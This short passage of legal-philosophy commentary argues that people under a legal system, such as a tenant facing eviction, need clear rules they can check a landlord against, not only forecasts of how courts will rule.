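The reply gives a good reason not to keep people ignorant of how courts behave, but Rex's subjects were asking for rules as well as forecasts. A tenant who knows that an eviction requires 30 days' notice can count the days and point out the mistake if the landlord gives 29. A forecast of a 92% chance of winning helps the tenant decide whether to go to court, but doesn't show what the landlord did wrong. When the rules are clear, the tenant can have both, because clear rules make rulings easy to predict. When the rules are unclear, a forecaster may still predict the result from something else, such as the judge's record, which leaves the tenant with a forecast but no clear rule.
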